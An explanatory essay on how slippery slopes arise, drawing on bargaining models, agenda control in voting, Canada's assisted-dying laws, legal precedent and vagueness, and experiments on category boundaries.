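A concession can also weaken the defender by showing the challenger how much the defender will tolerate. In Fearon's model the challenger knows this from the start, but real challengers have to guess. In Thucydides, Pericles warns the Athenians, "If you give in, you will immediately be confronted with some greater demand", because their enemies would think they had yielded out of fear.

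Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, found that this reasoning can fail even when the challenger is free to take back an offer that the defender has accepted. Suppose each side would win a war half the time and war would cost the challenger 0.1. Only the defender knows its own cost, which is 0.3 with probability 70% and 0.1 otherwise. A defender with the lower cost would let the challenger have up to 0.6 of the prize, and one with the higher cost would let it have up to 0.8. The challenger could safely demand 0.6, but it demands 0.8 because, even with the risk of war, that brings it 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 on average.

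If the defender accepts, the challenger knows it faces the weaker kind. But it has already asked for the most this kind would give, so it has nothing to gain by asking again. If the challenger had thought weakness less likely and demanded 0.6, both kinds would have accepted and it would have learned nothing. If the defender's cost can instead take any value in a range, the challenger may sometimes raise its demand after an acceptance, although the outcome approaches that of a single, final offer as both sides become more patient.

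*From Bottom of the Barrel to Cream of the Crop* (Tirole, 2016) studies longer relationships in which only the most willing remain over time. For example, an employer decides each month how much work to demand from someone who can accept or quit for good. The most that the worker will tolerate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A demand of 50 succeeds half the time and yields 25 on average, while a demand of 60 succeeds 40% of the time and yields 24, so the employer asks for 50. If the worker stays, the employer learns that the limit is at least 50. A demand of 50 is now certain to succeed, and a demand of 60 would succeed 80% of the time and yield 48. The employer should still ask for 50, because the worker's acceptance doubles the average yield of both demands and so doesn't make the larger one more attractive by comparison.

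*Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski, 2023) shows that this conclusion is fragile by adding small random changes in the receiver's willingness that the proposer cannot see. Suppose that the worker's underlying limit is between 50 and 100 but moves up or down by as much as 5 each month. The employer can safely demand 45. If it demands 46, the worker quits only if the underlying limit is close to 50 and that month's change lowers it by nearly the full 5. The chance of this is 1 in 1,000. Even if losing the worker would cost the employer 450, the expected loss is 0.45, less than the extra 1 it gains. A demand of 47 would gain the employer 2, but the worker would be four times as likely to quit.

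A small enough increase is therefore worth trying. When the worker stays, the employer becomes slightly more confident that the limit is high, and the same calculation favours another increase. Demands rise gradually, sometimes with a sudden jump, until the worker quits. The series ends differently from Fearon's because the receiver keeps the power to refuse and eventually uses it. The resulting breakdown leaves both sides worse off than a steady, moderate demand would have.

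If the receiver thinks only about the present, demands are certain to escalate until breakdown. A receiver that looks ahead may quit early because it expects worse to come. This threat restrains a proposer that can commit to a schedule of demands, unless the receiver is less patient than the proposer. A proposer that cannot commit is tempted to go further than it would have planned. In slides from December 2023, Gieczewski showed that breakdown is inevitable without commitment, however patient the two sides are, provided that extreme changes in willingness are rare enough and the proposer learns about each change afterwards. Breakdown would be easier to prevent if the receiver's preferences were stable or if the proposer could see what was shifting them.

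A receiver's suspicion can also deter the proposer. If the receiver would treat even a tiny increase as a sign that much larger ones are coming, it might quit at once, and a proposer who knows this may not attempt the increase. This somewhat supports drawing a sharp line, although the threat to quit works only if the receiver's fear of what follows is reasonable.

In all these models refusal is final, because it means war or the end of the relationship. Fey and colleagues contrast this with renting, where a tenant who refuses today's price can still rent tomorrow at a lower one. If a tenant accepts a high price, the owner learns to keep charging it, so tenants who foresee this have a reason to hold out and hide how much they would pay. The worry about revealing weakness is thus better founded when the receiver can refuse today and still accept later.

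*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that a challenger who recognises a defender's fear of looking weak can make up for it with a smaller demand or a side payment, and that the defender will then give way. Concern for reputation may therefore encourage salami tactics by giving the challenger a reason to start small.

### The conditions for a weakening concession

In Fearon's account, a concession weakens the next refusal only if the thing conceded is a source of the power to refuse. The defender's strength must fall about as fast as its holdings, or the concessions will stop before it has lost everything. Refusing must also harm the defender at every step, and the challenger must be able to take thin slices and act without the defender's consent. The defender does not need to be confused, forgetful or mistaken about what is coming.

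An acceptance leads to larger demands only if the challenger is unsure how much the defender will tolerate and has not already asked for as much as it dared. In Gieczewski's version, the defender's tolerance must also fluctuate in ways the challenger can't see when it makes its demand.

Both accounts treat the defender as a single party with fixed aims. But when a legislature or an electorate decides, a step can change how many legislators or voters want the next one, even if it changes no one's power.

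## First steps that change who supports the second

A town can reject street cameras with face recognition, buy plain cameras instead, and add face recognition a few years later, without any resident changing their opinion of surveillance. Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slippery slope. Buying the cameras makes face recognition cheaper to add, so people who objected only to the price now vote for it.

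### The street cameras

In the camera example, the moderates could safely accept plain cameras because they could still vote down the extras. Volokh's fuller version also accounts for the cost of the cameras. In principle, 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want plain cameras whose tapes are soon recycled, and 60% want cameras with face recognition and a permanent archive. But 30% of the people who like either kind of camera think cameras cost too much. Volokh also assumes that any change needs 55% of the vote, because most political systems have checks on change, such as a second chamber or the need for the executive's signature.

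The table shows how each group votes on four proposals. The "full system" means cameras with face recognition and archiving.

| Voters | Share | Full system at once | Plain cameras | Upgrade to full system | Remove all cameras after upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want no cameras | 20% | No | No | No | Yes |
| Want plain cameras, but not at this price | 6% | No | No | No | Yes |
| Want plain cameras and will pay | 14% | No | Yes | No | Yes |
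| Want the full system, but not at this price | 18% | No | No | Yes | No |
| Want the full system and will pay | 42% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total in favour | | 42% | 56% | 60% | 40% |

If someone proposes the full system at the start, it gets 42% of the vote and fails. Plain cameras get 56% and pass. Once the town has installed them, the upgrade costs nothing extra and gets 60%. The added votes come from the 18% who like the full system but thought cameras were poor value. They reason that the town has already spent the money, so it may as well get as much surveillance for it as possible.

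The people who regret the first vote are the 14% who wanted plain cameras and were willing to pay. Without them, plain cameras would have had only 42% of the vote. Their votes made the full system possible, though it is the option they like least.

They can't undo the mistake either. Proposals to go back to plain cameras or to remove the cameras each get 40%, short of the required 55%. Before the town bought anything, the 18% would have chosen no cameras over the full system, but removing the cameras now would not recover the money. If the town were renting the cameras and could stop paying, the 18% would vote to remove them, and removal would pass with 58%.

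The slope appears only if between about 8% and 31% of the people who like cameras object to the price. With fewer objectors, the full system would pass immediately, without an intermediate step, and with more, even the plain cameras would fail. Volokh's 30% is close to the upper limit. The example also depends on 60% of voters liking the full system in principle. Plain cameras remove an obstacle to something most people already wanted, which is bad for the 14% but not obviously bad for the town.

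Volokh advises people in the position of the 14% to ask how many of their current allies against the full system would switch sides once plain cameras were in place. Their coalition starts with 58% of the vote and needs more than 45% to block the upgrade, so losing 13 percentage points would be enough to defeat it, and it loses 18. If the 14% can foresee this, they should vote against the plain cameras, even though that means giving up a policy they like.

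### Costs other than money

Cameras are a tool that makes further surveillance cheaper, but a first step can also provide information, legal power or experience. With gun registration, the police would know whose houses to search, and they might gain the legal power to search them. Without a register, a government that wanted to confiscate guns would have to search every home, rely on informers or accept that many owners would ignore the law. Searching every home would also anger some voters who own no guns and might otherwise support a ban.

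In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids general searches, so the police could not lawfully search every home for guns. But if a register shows that someone owns a gun that is now illegal, a magistrate may find probable cause to issue a warrant for that person's home. Registration would then make confiscation easier to enforce without persuading anyone that confiscation is right. Volokh considers several ways in which registration might lead to confiscation and finds only these two fairly plausible.

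A first step can win over voters who doubt that a government can make a new policy work. If a small school voucher scheme has a few difficult years and then runs well, some of these voters may support a much larger one. Someone who opposes the larger scheme on principle therefore has a reason to oppose the small one too, to keep the government from learning how to run vouchers well. But a small scheme that keeps failing gives voters a good reason to reject a larger one.

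### When people prefer either extreme

The 18% of voters in the camera example have what Volokh calls multi-peaked preferences: they prefer either extreme to the option in the middle. They would most like no cameras, then the full system. Plain cameras come last because the town would pay the full price for less surveillance. Volokh treats the cost-lowering slope as a special case of a wider pattern in which the middle position is unstable because too many people would rather leave it in one direction or the other.

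Passing a law can create support for enforcing it strictly, which Volokh calls an "enforcement need" slippery slope. In his example, marijuana is legal, and voters can leave it legal, ban it with light enforcement, or ban it with strict enforcement. Twenty percent of voters think a ban would be slightly unwise but an unenforced law would be worse, because it teaches people to ignore the law. A strict ban would fail with 50% of the vote if proposed first, but a lightly enforced ban passes with 60%. The 20% who dislike unenforced laws then vote for strict enforcement, which also gets 60%.

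Voters were evenly divided between legal marijuana and a strict ban from the beginning. Changing the law requires 55% of the vote, so once the strict ban is in force, a proposal to restore legal marijuana would get only 50% and fail. A supermajority rule that protects the existing law against sudden change protects an unwanted outcome just as well once a series of steps has produced it.

This example is in one way more troubling than the cameras. The strict ban never had majority support over the original law, and no money was lost that would explain why voters didn't return to it. But Volokh invented the percentages in both cases, so the examples show only that such slopes are possible. How common they are depends on how many real voters rank the middle option last.

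### Power and momentum

A first step can also change how many people are on each side. If registration is burdensome enough, fewer people will buy guns, and people without guns are more likely to support confiscation. Suppose that 40% of voters own guns, and that 10% of owners and 70% of non-owners support confiscation, for a total of 46%. If ownership falls to 30%, and the people who no longer own guns think like other non-owners, support rises to 52%. Volokh calls this a political power slippery slope. As in Fearon's model of territory, the first concession leaves the side that made it less able to refuse the next. A political momentum slope works through expectations. When supporters of gun control win a vote on registration, they look stronger, which makes it easier for them to persuade legislators to go further. Momentum is probably less reliable than a change in numbers, since a defeat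 can also motivate the losing side.

### How the order of votes decides the outcome

Before the town buys any cameras, 56% of voters prefer plain cameras to none, 60% prefer the full system to plain cameras, and 58% prefer no cameras to the full system. Each option loses to one of the others, so a series of majority votes can lead back to the option it started from. The result depends on which proposals come to a vote, in which order, and when the voting stops. Political scientists call control over these choices agenda control.

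*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed how much power this could give. If people disagree about at least two issues at once, such as how much to spend and where to spend it, and vote at each stage for whichever option they like better, a series of majority votes can almost always lead from any starting point to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences and found that the series can end at an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative.

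Three voters and four options are enough to produce such an outcome. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives a set of preferences that we can apply to a dispute over a town park. Three councillors rank the possible uses of the land as follows.

| Councillor | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Park | Car park | Shop | Library |
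| Ben | Shop | Library | Park | Car park |
| Cal | Library | Park | Car park | Shop |

The mayor has no vote but decides what to propose, and wants a car park. If the mayor proposes it immediately, all three councillors vote to keep the park. So the mayor first proposes a library, which beats the park with the votes of Ben and Cal. A shop then beats the library with the votes of Ann and Ben, and a car park beats the shop with the votes of Ann and Cal. A majority approved each step, but the council has ended up with something that every councillor likes less than the park.

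Earlier research found that voters' foresight restrains a proposer who has to announce the whole sequence in advance. In this example, the mayor could then get a shop but not a car park. Ali and colleagues found that foresight may no longer help when the proposer can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote.

Suppose there will be exactly three votes and everyone can work out what will happen. If the councillors reject the library in the first vote, the mayor will propose it again in the second. It will pass, and a shop will replace it in the third. If they accept the library in the first vote, the mayor can use the other two to get the shop and then the car park. The first vote is therefore a choice between ending up with a shop and ending up with a car park. Ann and Cal both prefer the car park, so they vote for the library, even though it is Ann's least favourite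 option.

Ann and Cal would both rather keep the park than have a car park, but they can't credibly promise each other to keep voting for it. If the park survived until the last vote, Cal would join Ben in replacing it with a library. The councillors lose even though they think clearly and look ahead, because each will vote for whatever is best at the time, and the mayor can adjust each proposal to the result of the last vote.

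Ali and colleagues proved that a proposer with enough rounds always gets the outcome they want most if, for every other outcome, there is an alternative that both the proposer and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when a decision involves three or more separate issues. It also holds when the proposer can offer side payments, unless the voting rule gives someone a veto. A proposer can therefore gain by bundling a simple question with others. In the council example, one round of voting would give the mayor a library, two a shop, and three a car park. But the proposer also benefits from a deadline. In earlier models that Ali and colleagues cite, the group can reopen the question indefinitely, and this greatly reduces the proposer's power.

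### Limits on the proposer

The mayor knows exactly how each councillor ranks the four options. Feld, Grofman and Miller point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (1989) that McKelvey's result also requires this knowledge, as well as voters willing to approve a proposal they barely prefer to the existing policy. Even when both conditions hold, moving away from the centre of opinion may take an impractical number of votes, or a series of proposals that swing wildly from one side to the other.

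The size of a circle called the yolk indicates how hard it is for a proposer to lead voters far from the centre. If each voter's favourite policy is a point on a map, many lines across the map have no more than half of the points on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches all of these lines. When it is small, voters come close to having a shared centre and are hard to lead far from it.

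Limiting how far each proposal can move makes the proposer's task even harder, and the difficulty grows with distance from the centre. Small steps help a challenger whose rival must start a fight to stop them, but in this kind of voting they can hinder the proposer, who needs large jumps to build a new majority each time.

The result also depends on the rules of debate. Feld and colleagues note that British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the existing policy into the last vote. If the council followed this rule, the winner of the earlier rounds would have to beat the park. The car park would lose by three votes to none, and the mayor could get nothing better than the library. The mayor's method depends on comparing each proposal with the winner of the previous vote, whereas the final vote under this rule compares the overall result with the original policy. The rule is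 less useful when each step takes effect before the next vote, as with the town's cameras, because the town has already spent the money by the time anyone compares the full system with having no cameras.

### What changes when one person decides

Agenda control of this kind cannot work on a single person with consistent preferences. Someone who prefers a library to a park, a shop to a library and a car park to a shop must also prefer the car park to the park. If Ann were the only councillor, she would keep the park. Ben, deciding alone, would accept the library and then the shop, and he would stop there because he prefers the shop to the car park. A person who approves only changes they prefer to the present situation can't end up with something they like less than the original, as long as they judge each option correctly and their preferences stay the same.

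Multi-peaked preferences don't trap such a person either. Someone who likes plain cameras least will refuse them, and someone who likes them best will accept them and refuse the upgrade. The slope in Volokh's examples exists because one group's votes carry the first step and another group's help carry the second. Volokh leaves aside people who fear that they will change their own minds.

A single decider can still suffer from falling costs if they misjudge the first step. Suppose a homeowner would pay up to 100 for an extension and accepts a builder's estimate of 80. After the homeowner has paid, the builder reports that the extension will be unusable without another 40 of work. Paying is now the right choice, because 40 buys something worth 100. But the total is 120, which the homeowner would have refused at the start. Each decision was reasonable given what the homeowner knew, and the loss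 came from not knowing about the second step when taking the first.

A person's preferences can also resemble those of a committee. Someone who compares plans on price, appearance and usefulness, and always picks the one that is better on two of the three, can end up in the same cycle as the council. So can an organisation that lets different members of staff approve different steps. In both cases, the approvals may all carry the same signature without following a single consistent ranking.

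### Equal treatment

People may also reject the middle option because it seems unfair. Volokh's example is a state that funds only public schools and considers vouchers for private ones. Some voters would prefer no vouchers, but think that if vouchers exist, excluding religious schools is discriminatory. With the same percentages as in the marijuana example, vouchers for all private schools get 50% and fail if proposed first. But vouchers for secular schools pass with 60%, and extending them to religious schools then also passes with 60%. Volokh calls this an equality slippery slope.

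A court can also force the second step when the legislature would have preferred to stop at the first. The legislature might approve vouchers for secular schools only, and judges might then rule that the constitution requires it to include religious schools. Legislators who worried about this would have been right, however firmly they intended to keep the vouchers secular. Volokh thinks judges may be especially likely to reject an awkward compromise, because they have to give principled reasons for the distinctions they draw.

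### Assisted dying in Canada

Volokh mentions assisted suicide as another area where equality slopes could occur, and Canada seems at first to be a clear example. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the country's total ban in *Carter v. Canada*. Parliament responded in June 2016 with a law that the Department of Justice Canada describes as creating an end-of-life system for people suffering intolerably while dying. One condition was that the person's natural death be "reasonably foreseeable".

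The Superior Court of Quebec found this condition unconstitutional in *Truchon* on 11 September 2019, partly because it violated the right to equal treatment. Parliament responded on 17 March 2021 by opening a second route for people whose death was not foreseeable, as the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-62* explains.

This change made mental illness a separate question. The 2016 law had not barred people with mental disorders, but someone whose only condition was a mental illness would rarely have been close to a natural death. Once that was no longer required, such people might have qualified, so the 2021 law explicitly excluded them. A Senate amendment to the bill, however, gave the exclusion an expiry date. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026), a statement on the latest bill's effect on constitutional rights, the exclusion was due to end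 in March 2023, but Parliament postponed the date to March 2024 and then to March 2027.

In June 2026 a committee of both houses recommended excluding mental illness from medical assistance in dying (MAID) indefinitely. Three of its senators dissented. In *Dissenting Report*, Moodie, Wallin and Wells (2026) criticised the committee's procedure and the quality of its evidence, and wanted the government to ask the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The government sided with the majority and on 27 October introduced Bill C-41, which would make the exclusion indefinite (Aiello, 2026, *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness*). The bill would also let people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease request an assisted death in advance, in provinces that pass legislation to allow it.

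The House of Commons approved the bill in principle on 17 November by 225 votes to 89 and sent it to a committee for study, according to Horizon's *Assisted-dying legislation advances in Parliament amid controversy over safeguards* (2026). In late November 2026 it was not yet law. People whose only condition is a mental illness remain excluded, but the exclusion will end in March 2027 unless Parliament acts.

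The bill also shows agenda control. *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Conservative MPs and a Liberal who had chaired a committee on assisted dying wanted the House to vote separately on mental illness and advance requests. The government combined the two, so MPs who wanted the exclusion but disliked advance requests had to accept both or risk losing the exclusion. Nearly 40 Conservatives voted for the bill, some despite their concerns. In the column *On Parliament Hill*, Conservative MP Falk (2026) argues that separate votes could have had very different results.

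### Slippage or intended reform?

Critics see a law meant for the dying that was extended within five years to people who were not dying, with mental illness to be added next. The House of Commons of Canada's *An Act to amend the Criminal Code (medical assistance in dying)* (2025), a bill to exclude mental illness permanently, states in its preamble that the present system "risks normalizing assisted dying as a solution" for people with mental disorders. openparliament.ca's *An Act to amend An Act to amend the Criminal Code* (2024) records the Conservative MP Ed Fast's complaint in February 2024 that the government was choosing to "further delay, but not cancel" the extension to mental illness.

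Others see a reform that Parliament had partly planned. *An Act to amend the Criminal Code and to make related amendments* (Parliament of Canada, 2016) ordered independent reviews of advance requests, requests by mature minors and requests based only on mental illness, so legislators who voted for it knew that these extensions were under consideration. But they had not approved the extensions by ordering reviews, and some may have accepted the reviews to put off the decision.

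Supporters of wider access also describe a slippery slope, but in the opposite direction. *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion* (MAiD in Canada, Magennis and Carlson, 2026) complains that an exclusion Parliament introduced for two years was extended to three, then six, and may now have no end date.

The history does not fit Volokh's equality slope very well. That slope needs people who would accept either a total ban or broad access but object to the compromise between them. After *Carter*, the Canadian courts no longer accepted a total ban, so the judge in *Truchon* was not choosing between two acceptable extremes. Better evidence would be legislators who opposed assisted dying in 2016 but voted to extend it in 2021 because the narrower law seemed unfair. Equality arguments have also failed so far to extend access to mental illness, even though the exclusion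 had an expiry date and would have lapsed if Parliament had not acted twice to prevent it.

The order of events also doesn't prove that the 2016 law caused the 2021 one. A common cause could have produced both. The courts were applying constitutional rights older than either law, and they might have widened access whatever Parliament had done in 2016. If the second change was 90% likely with or without the first, the same sequence could have occurred without a slippery slope.

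Without the 2016 law, the Supreme Court's ruling against the total ban would have taken effect with no requirement that death be near. The law may therefore have held access back for five years rather than started its expansion. The 2021 law is more likely to have caused what came next, because it made mental illness an urgent question by dropping the requirement that death be foreseeable. But the result so far has been two postponements and a bill to make the exclusion of mental illness indefinite.

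### When a first step creates a majority for the second

These slopes need several decision-makers who want different things, or one whose preferences are inconsistent. Some of B's initial opponents must prefer B to A once A is in place, or A must reduce the number or influence of B's opponents. This must shift enough support to change the result of the vote. Someone must also be able to propose B after A has passed, and those who wanted only A must have no reliable way to rule B out beforehand.

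The outcome lasts only if something prevents a return to the starting point, such as money already spent, a supermajority rule, or a proposer who never puts the original option to another vote. The steps don't have to be small, and the voters don't have to be deceived or short-sighted. A single decider with consistent preferences is safe from majority cycles, but can still end up worse off if the first step hides the downsides of what follows.

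All of this can happen even if the first step doesn't change anyone's views on surveillance, drugs or assisted dying. But people often treat an accepted decision as a reason to accept a similar one.

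## Precedent, vagueness and lines that are hard to hold

When a professor lets one student take a missed exam later, the next student with a similar excuse can point out that the professor has already said yes. The first decision made a refusal harder to explain, even though it did not shift any power or make another exam easier to set.

### Four layers of argument

Rizzo and Whitman sort arguments into four layers to show how one decision becomes a reason for another. The lowest layer consists of decisions about particular cases. Above these are rules, which match a type of situation with an action. A rule has to leave out most of the facts of each case. For example, a rule that makes the driver behind liable for a rear-end collision applies whatever the colour of the cars. The next layer consists of theories, which justify rules by explaining why some facts matter and others do not. The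 highest layer is the research programme, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's term for the broad assumptions that a community shares and that limit which theories its members take seriously. To settle an argument in one layer, people usually appeal to the layer above.

In Rizzo and Whitman's example, a student asks for a make-up exam, and the professor refuses because the rule requires a doctor's note. The student answers that her great-aunt has died, and that the rule should cover a death in the family because it is meant to excuse people who have a good reason. She is now arguing about the rule instead of the decision, and she relies on a theory of the rule's purpose. The professor could accept her theory but reply that a great-aunt is too distant a relative, or could propose another theory, that the rule also exists to limit professors' discretion. Saying that the rule exists to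 spare the professor work would not help, because hardly anyone at a university would accept that justification.

If the professor gives way, it may be unclear whether he or she has made a single exception to the rule requiring a doctor's note or has extended the rule to cover bereavement. The next student will naturally say that the rule has changed.

### How similar cases lead to a dissimilar one

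The sorites puzzle takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap, but anyone who repeats this reasoning often enough has to call a single grain a heap. Words like "heap", "tall" and "bald" have clear cases at both ends and no obvious boundary between them. Rizzo and Whitman argue that this vagueness can produce a slippery slope when people decide cases one at a time and follow precedent. They call the process "sorites with precedent".

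In one model, every possible case falls on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for acting and 0 is the clearest case against it. Decision-makers treat two cases as similar if their scores differ by less than 0.1. The first case scores 0.95, so they act. The next scores 0.9, which is similar to 0.95, so they act again. Then come 0.85, 0.8 and so on. By the eighteenth case they are acting at 0.1, where almost everything counts against it.

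Every comparison in this series is correct, but it is a mistake to assume that similarity carries over from one pair of cases to the next. The deciders compare each case with the latest precedent, so their baseline moves. If they compared each case with the original 0.95, they would accept 0.9 and refuse 0.85.

The exam rule could slide in the same way. Suppose that after the student whose great-aunt died, the professor excuses one whose grandmother is seriously ill, then one who spent the night in hospital with a friend, then one who sat up with a friend after a break-up. Next comes a student who could not sleep after his own break-up, and finally one who could not sleep because he was worried about the exam. No professor would write a rule that excuses students for worrying about exams, but "a good reason" is vague, each excuse is close to the last, and the professor feels a duty to treat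 like cases alike. To stop, the professor has to explain to one student why his excuse is meaningfully worse than the previous one, and may have no convincing explanation.

Rizzo and Whitman argue that people do not notice the slide because checking takes effort. If one case resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the first often resembles the third, so relying on the latest precedent is usually a reasonable shortcut. This shortcut is less reliable when the basis of the resemblance changes along the way. An orange is like a banana because both are fruit, and a banana is like a cigar because of its shape, but an orange is not much like a cigar. Courts that reason by analogy do not always state which theory makes two cases alike, so the basis can change in the same way over a line of rulings. Judges can also find more resemblances when they hold more theories between them.

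A precise theory does not always prevent this. Suppose the theory is that courts should cancel any contract that left one party worse off than having no contract. The standard is clear, but judges rarely have the information to apply it directly, so they compare each case with an obvious one, such as a contract signed at gunpoint. By analogy, they might then cancel a contract signed under a threat to kill someone's pet, and then one signed under a threat to reveal an embarrassing secret. Rizzo and Whitman call this "empirical vagueness". Even a numerical cut-off can come under pressure, since people just outside it can ask why it is not one point further on.

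The outcome also depends on which cases come first. If the deciders had begun with a clear refusal at 0.05, the same reasoning could have led them to refuse when they plainly should have acted. If the second case had scored 0.5, they would have seen no resemblance to the case at 0.95 and could have refused it, setting a precedent for refusal. A long slide needs cases to arrive in a convenient order, which is more likely when somebody who wants the slide chooses which cases to bring.

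### Lenient judges and separate rulings

Judges may make more and more exceptions even if they never confuse one case with another. Rizzo and Whitman call this process "Humean beneficence", after the philosopher David Hume, who observed that general rules of justice sometimes take property from a generous man with a faulty title and give it to a rich miser. A judge who pities the generous man would like to make an exception, but also wants a reputation for following precedent. At first only the most compassionate judge takes the risk. That exception makes the next one look less like defiance of precedent, so a slightly less compassionate judge makes one too.

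Suppose ten judges apply the same rule. The most lenient will make an exception without any precedent, the next will do so after one earlier exception, the next after two, and so on up to the strictest, who needs nine. Eventually all ten make exceptions. But if the most lenient judge retires before the first case, the other nine keep to the rule indefinitely, although none of them has changed their mind. Even the judges who make exceptions may think the law has become too lenient, because each has the satisfaction of helping the person in court, while everyone shares the harm from less secure property and contracts.

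Decisions that different people made for different reasons can also combine into something few of them wanted. In Rizzo and Whitman's example of "separately validated propositions", 51% of voters support more generous welfare. Once it exists, a different 51% support restricting immigration to limit the cost, even though 98% preferred the original policies to the combination. This is a voting cycle like the town council's. Courts can produce a similar result through precedent. Under *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that protected abortion, a fetus was not a legal person, yet American courts treated fetuses as persons in some criminal cases, such as when a drunk driver killed one. A later court that insisted on consistency might have extended either principle to cases that the judges who adopted it never meant it to cover. The Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in 2022 without ruling that a fetus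 is a person.

Rizzo and Whitman's remaining process, altered incentives, explains their milk and health-care examples. It is similar to Volokh's cost-lowering slope and can occur even when the two decisions do not look alike.

### Whether other people will keep to the line

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer's *Slippery Slopes* (1985) explains why pointing out a difference between two cases does not defeat a slippery slope argument. In the definition that Rizzo and Whitman quote from it, the person making the argument concedes that the present case is "facially innocuous" and can state how it differs from the danger case, but claims that allowing the present case will make the danger case more likely anyway. The remaining dispute is over whether other people are likely to draw the line at that difference. Volokh asks the same question, and logic alone cannot answer it.

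The litigation over a planned Nazi march in Skokie, Illinois, shows the contrast. The village had made it an offence to spread material that promoted racial or religious hatred. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 1978, partly because an exception for speech that inflicts "psychic trauma" might justify banning any speech that causes anger or unrest. The court thought the two kinds of speech "indistinguishable in principle". If so, the justification for the ban was already too broad, whatever later courts might do. Someone making Schauer's kind of argument would accept that a court could write an exception only for Nazis who march past Holocaust survivors, but would ask what judges would do when the next offended group wanted the same protection.

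### When people infer that existing law is right

Precedent can also change what people believe. Volokh calls this an attitude-altering slippery slope. People see that a rule exists, conclude it is probably right, and then support other measures that seem to rest on the same justification.

His main example begins with *Smith v. Maryland*, a Supreme Court decision that let the police record, without a warrant, the telephone numbers a person dialled. More than twenty years later, Americans debated whether the police should be able to track Internet use in a similar way. Most people on both sides assumed the telephone ruling was correct and argued only about how closely the Internet resembled the telephone. Few asked whether the police should have had the original power, although a ruling that something is constitutional does not show that it is wise.

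This inference is sometimes reasonable. For someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote, its illegality is evidence that it is dangerous, since Congress probably consulted experts. But anyone who relies on Congress in this way also adopts its mistakes.

People may also remember a decision as broader than it was. The Supreme Court gave three reasons for its telephone ruling: dialled numbers reveal little about a conversation, callers know that the telephone company records them, and people cannot expect privacy in what they voluntarily hand to someone else. In Volokh's view, the second reason did not apply to the Internet, but it had been forgotten by the time of the later debate. Similarly, some people may see red-light cameras as proof that the police may photograph lawbreakers, while others may see them as proof that the police may film everyone in public. Only the broader reading supports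 cameras throughout the city.

Judges draw inferences from legislation too. In *Baker v. State*, the Supreme Court of Vermont held that the state had to give same-sex couples the benefits of marriage. The state argued that it had an interest in children being raised by a mother and a father. The court answered that the legislature had contradicted this claim by opening adoption to same-sex couples, and it also cited laws against discrimination and hate crimes. Some people had earlier called it "arrant nonsense" to warn that a hate-crime law would lead to gay marriage. Volokh admits that the court might have ruled the same way without these laws, and that many people welcomed the result, but the judges evidently expected the argument based on these laws to persuade their readers.

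Volokh conjectures that slopes of this kind are most likely when people have no strong opinion of their own, trust the institution that made the rule and find the subject complicated. He calls these conjectures plausible but unproven.

A first step can also make the next one look moderate. In an experiment that Volokh describes, half of the people who compared a cheap camera with a mid-range one thought the mid-range camera was the better deal. When an expensive model was added, people favoured the mid-range camera over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. A total handgun ban might gain support in the same way. It looks extreme when the other options are no ban and a ban on cheap handguns, but moderate when they are a ban on cheap handguns and a ban on all firearms.

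### Does accepting a borderline case widen the category?

*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) proposes that many slopes work by moving the boundary of a category. Once people accept an item near the edge as a member, items slightly further out seem to belong as well. If so, a slippery slope argument should be more convincing when the first step and the feared outcome are more alike.

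They had already tested this idea in *The Slippery Slope Argument* (2006), with 60 psychology students at Cardiff University. The students read about an imaginary Finnish scheme to protect places with an unusually high number of large animal species. The government had refused to protect places with 114 and 149 species and had protected places with 224 and 259. Thirty students then learned that it had protected one more place, and had to decide whether a place with 179 species also qualified. Eleven of the 15 students who were told the extra place had 194 species said yes, but none of the 15 who were told it had 218 did.

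The other 30 students rated the argument that the extra place should not be protected because the place with 179 species would then be protected too. They found it more convincing when the extra place had 194 species (an average rating of 4.0) than when it had 218 (2.6).

In *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, Corner (2008) then had 40 students make the decision twice, first after hearing about the place with 218 species and again after hearing about the one with 194. A minority accepted the place with 179 species the first time and half did the second time, and nobody switched from yes to no. In another experiment, 52 students read about an island that was dividing crimes into those with sentences of less than 20 years and those with longer ones. They rated how far assault with a gun belonged in the lesser category, given that another type of assault was already there. The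 average rating was 5.2 out of 10 when the other assault involved a knife and 3.8 when it involved no weapon. The corresponding slippery slope argument scored 5.0 and 2.7.

These results show that people use earlier decisions to classify new cases, but not that a line moved. The students may have assumed that the Finnish government had a fixed threshold and tried to work out where it was. Suppose they thought it equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest refusal and the lowest approval. The chance that 179 qualifies is then 30/45, or 67%, after an approval at 194, and 30/69, or 43%, after an approval at 218. A student who gave the likelier answer would say yes in the first group and no in the second, much as the students did. Nobody in the experiments had their own standard to defend, and nobody judged a place with 164 after learning that the government had accepted 179.

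Accepting one case can also make the next seem less acceptable. Stewart, Brown and Chater found that people classified a borderline item less accurately just after seeing a distant member of its own category than after seeing a distant member of the other category. The distant member of its own category apparently makes the borderline item seem not to belong. An accepted case may therefore widen a category only if it is close to the next case.

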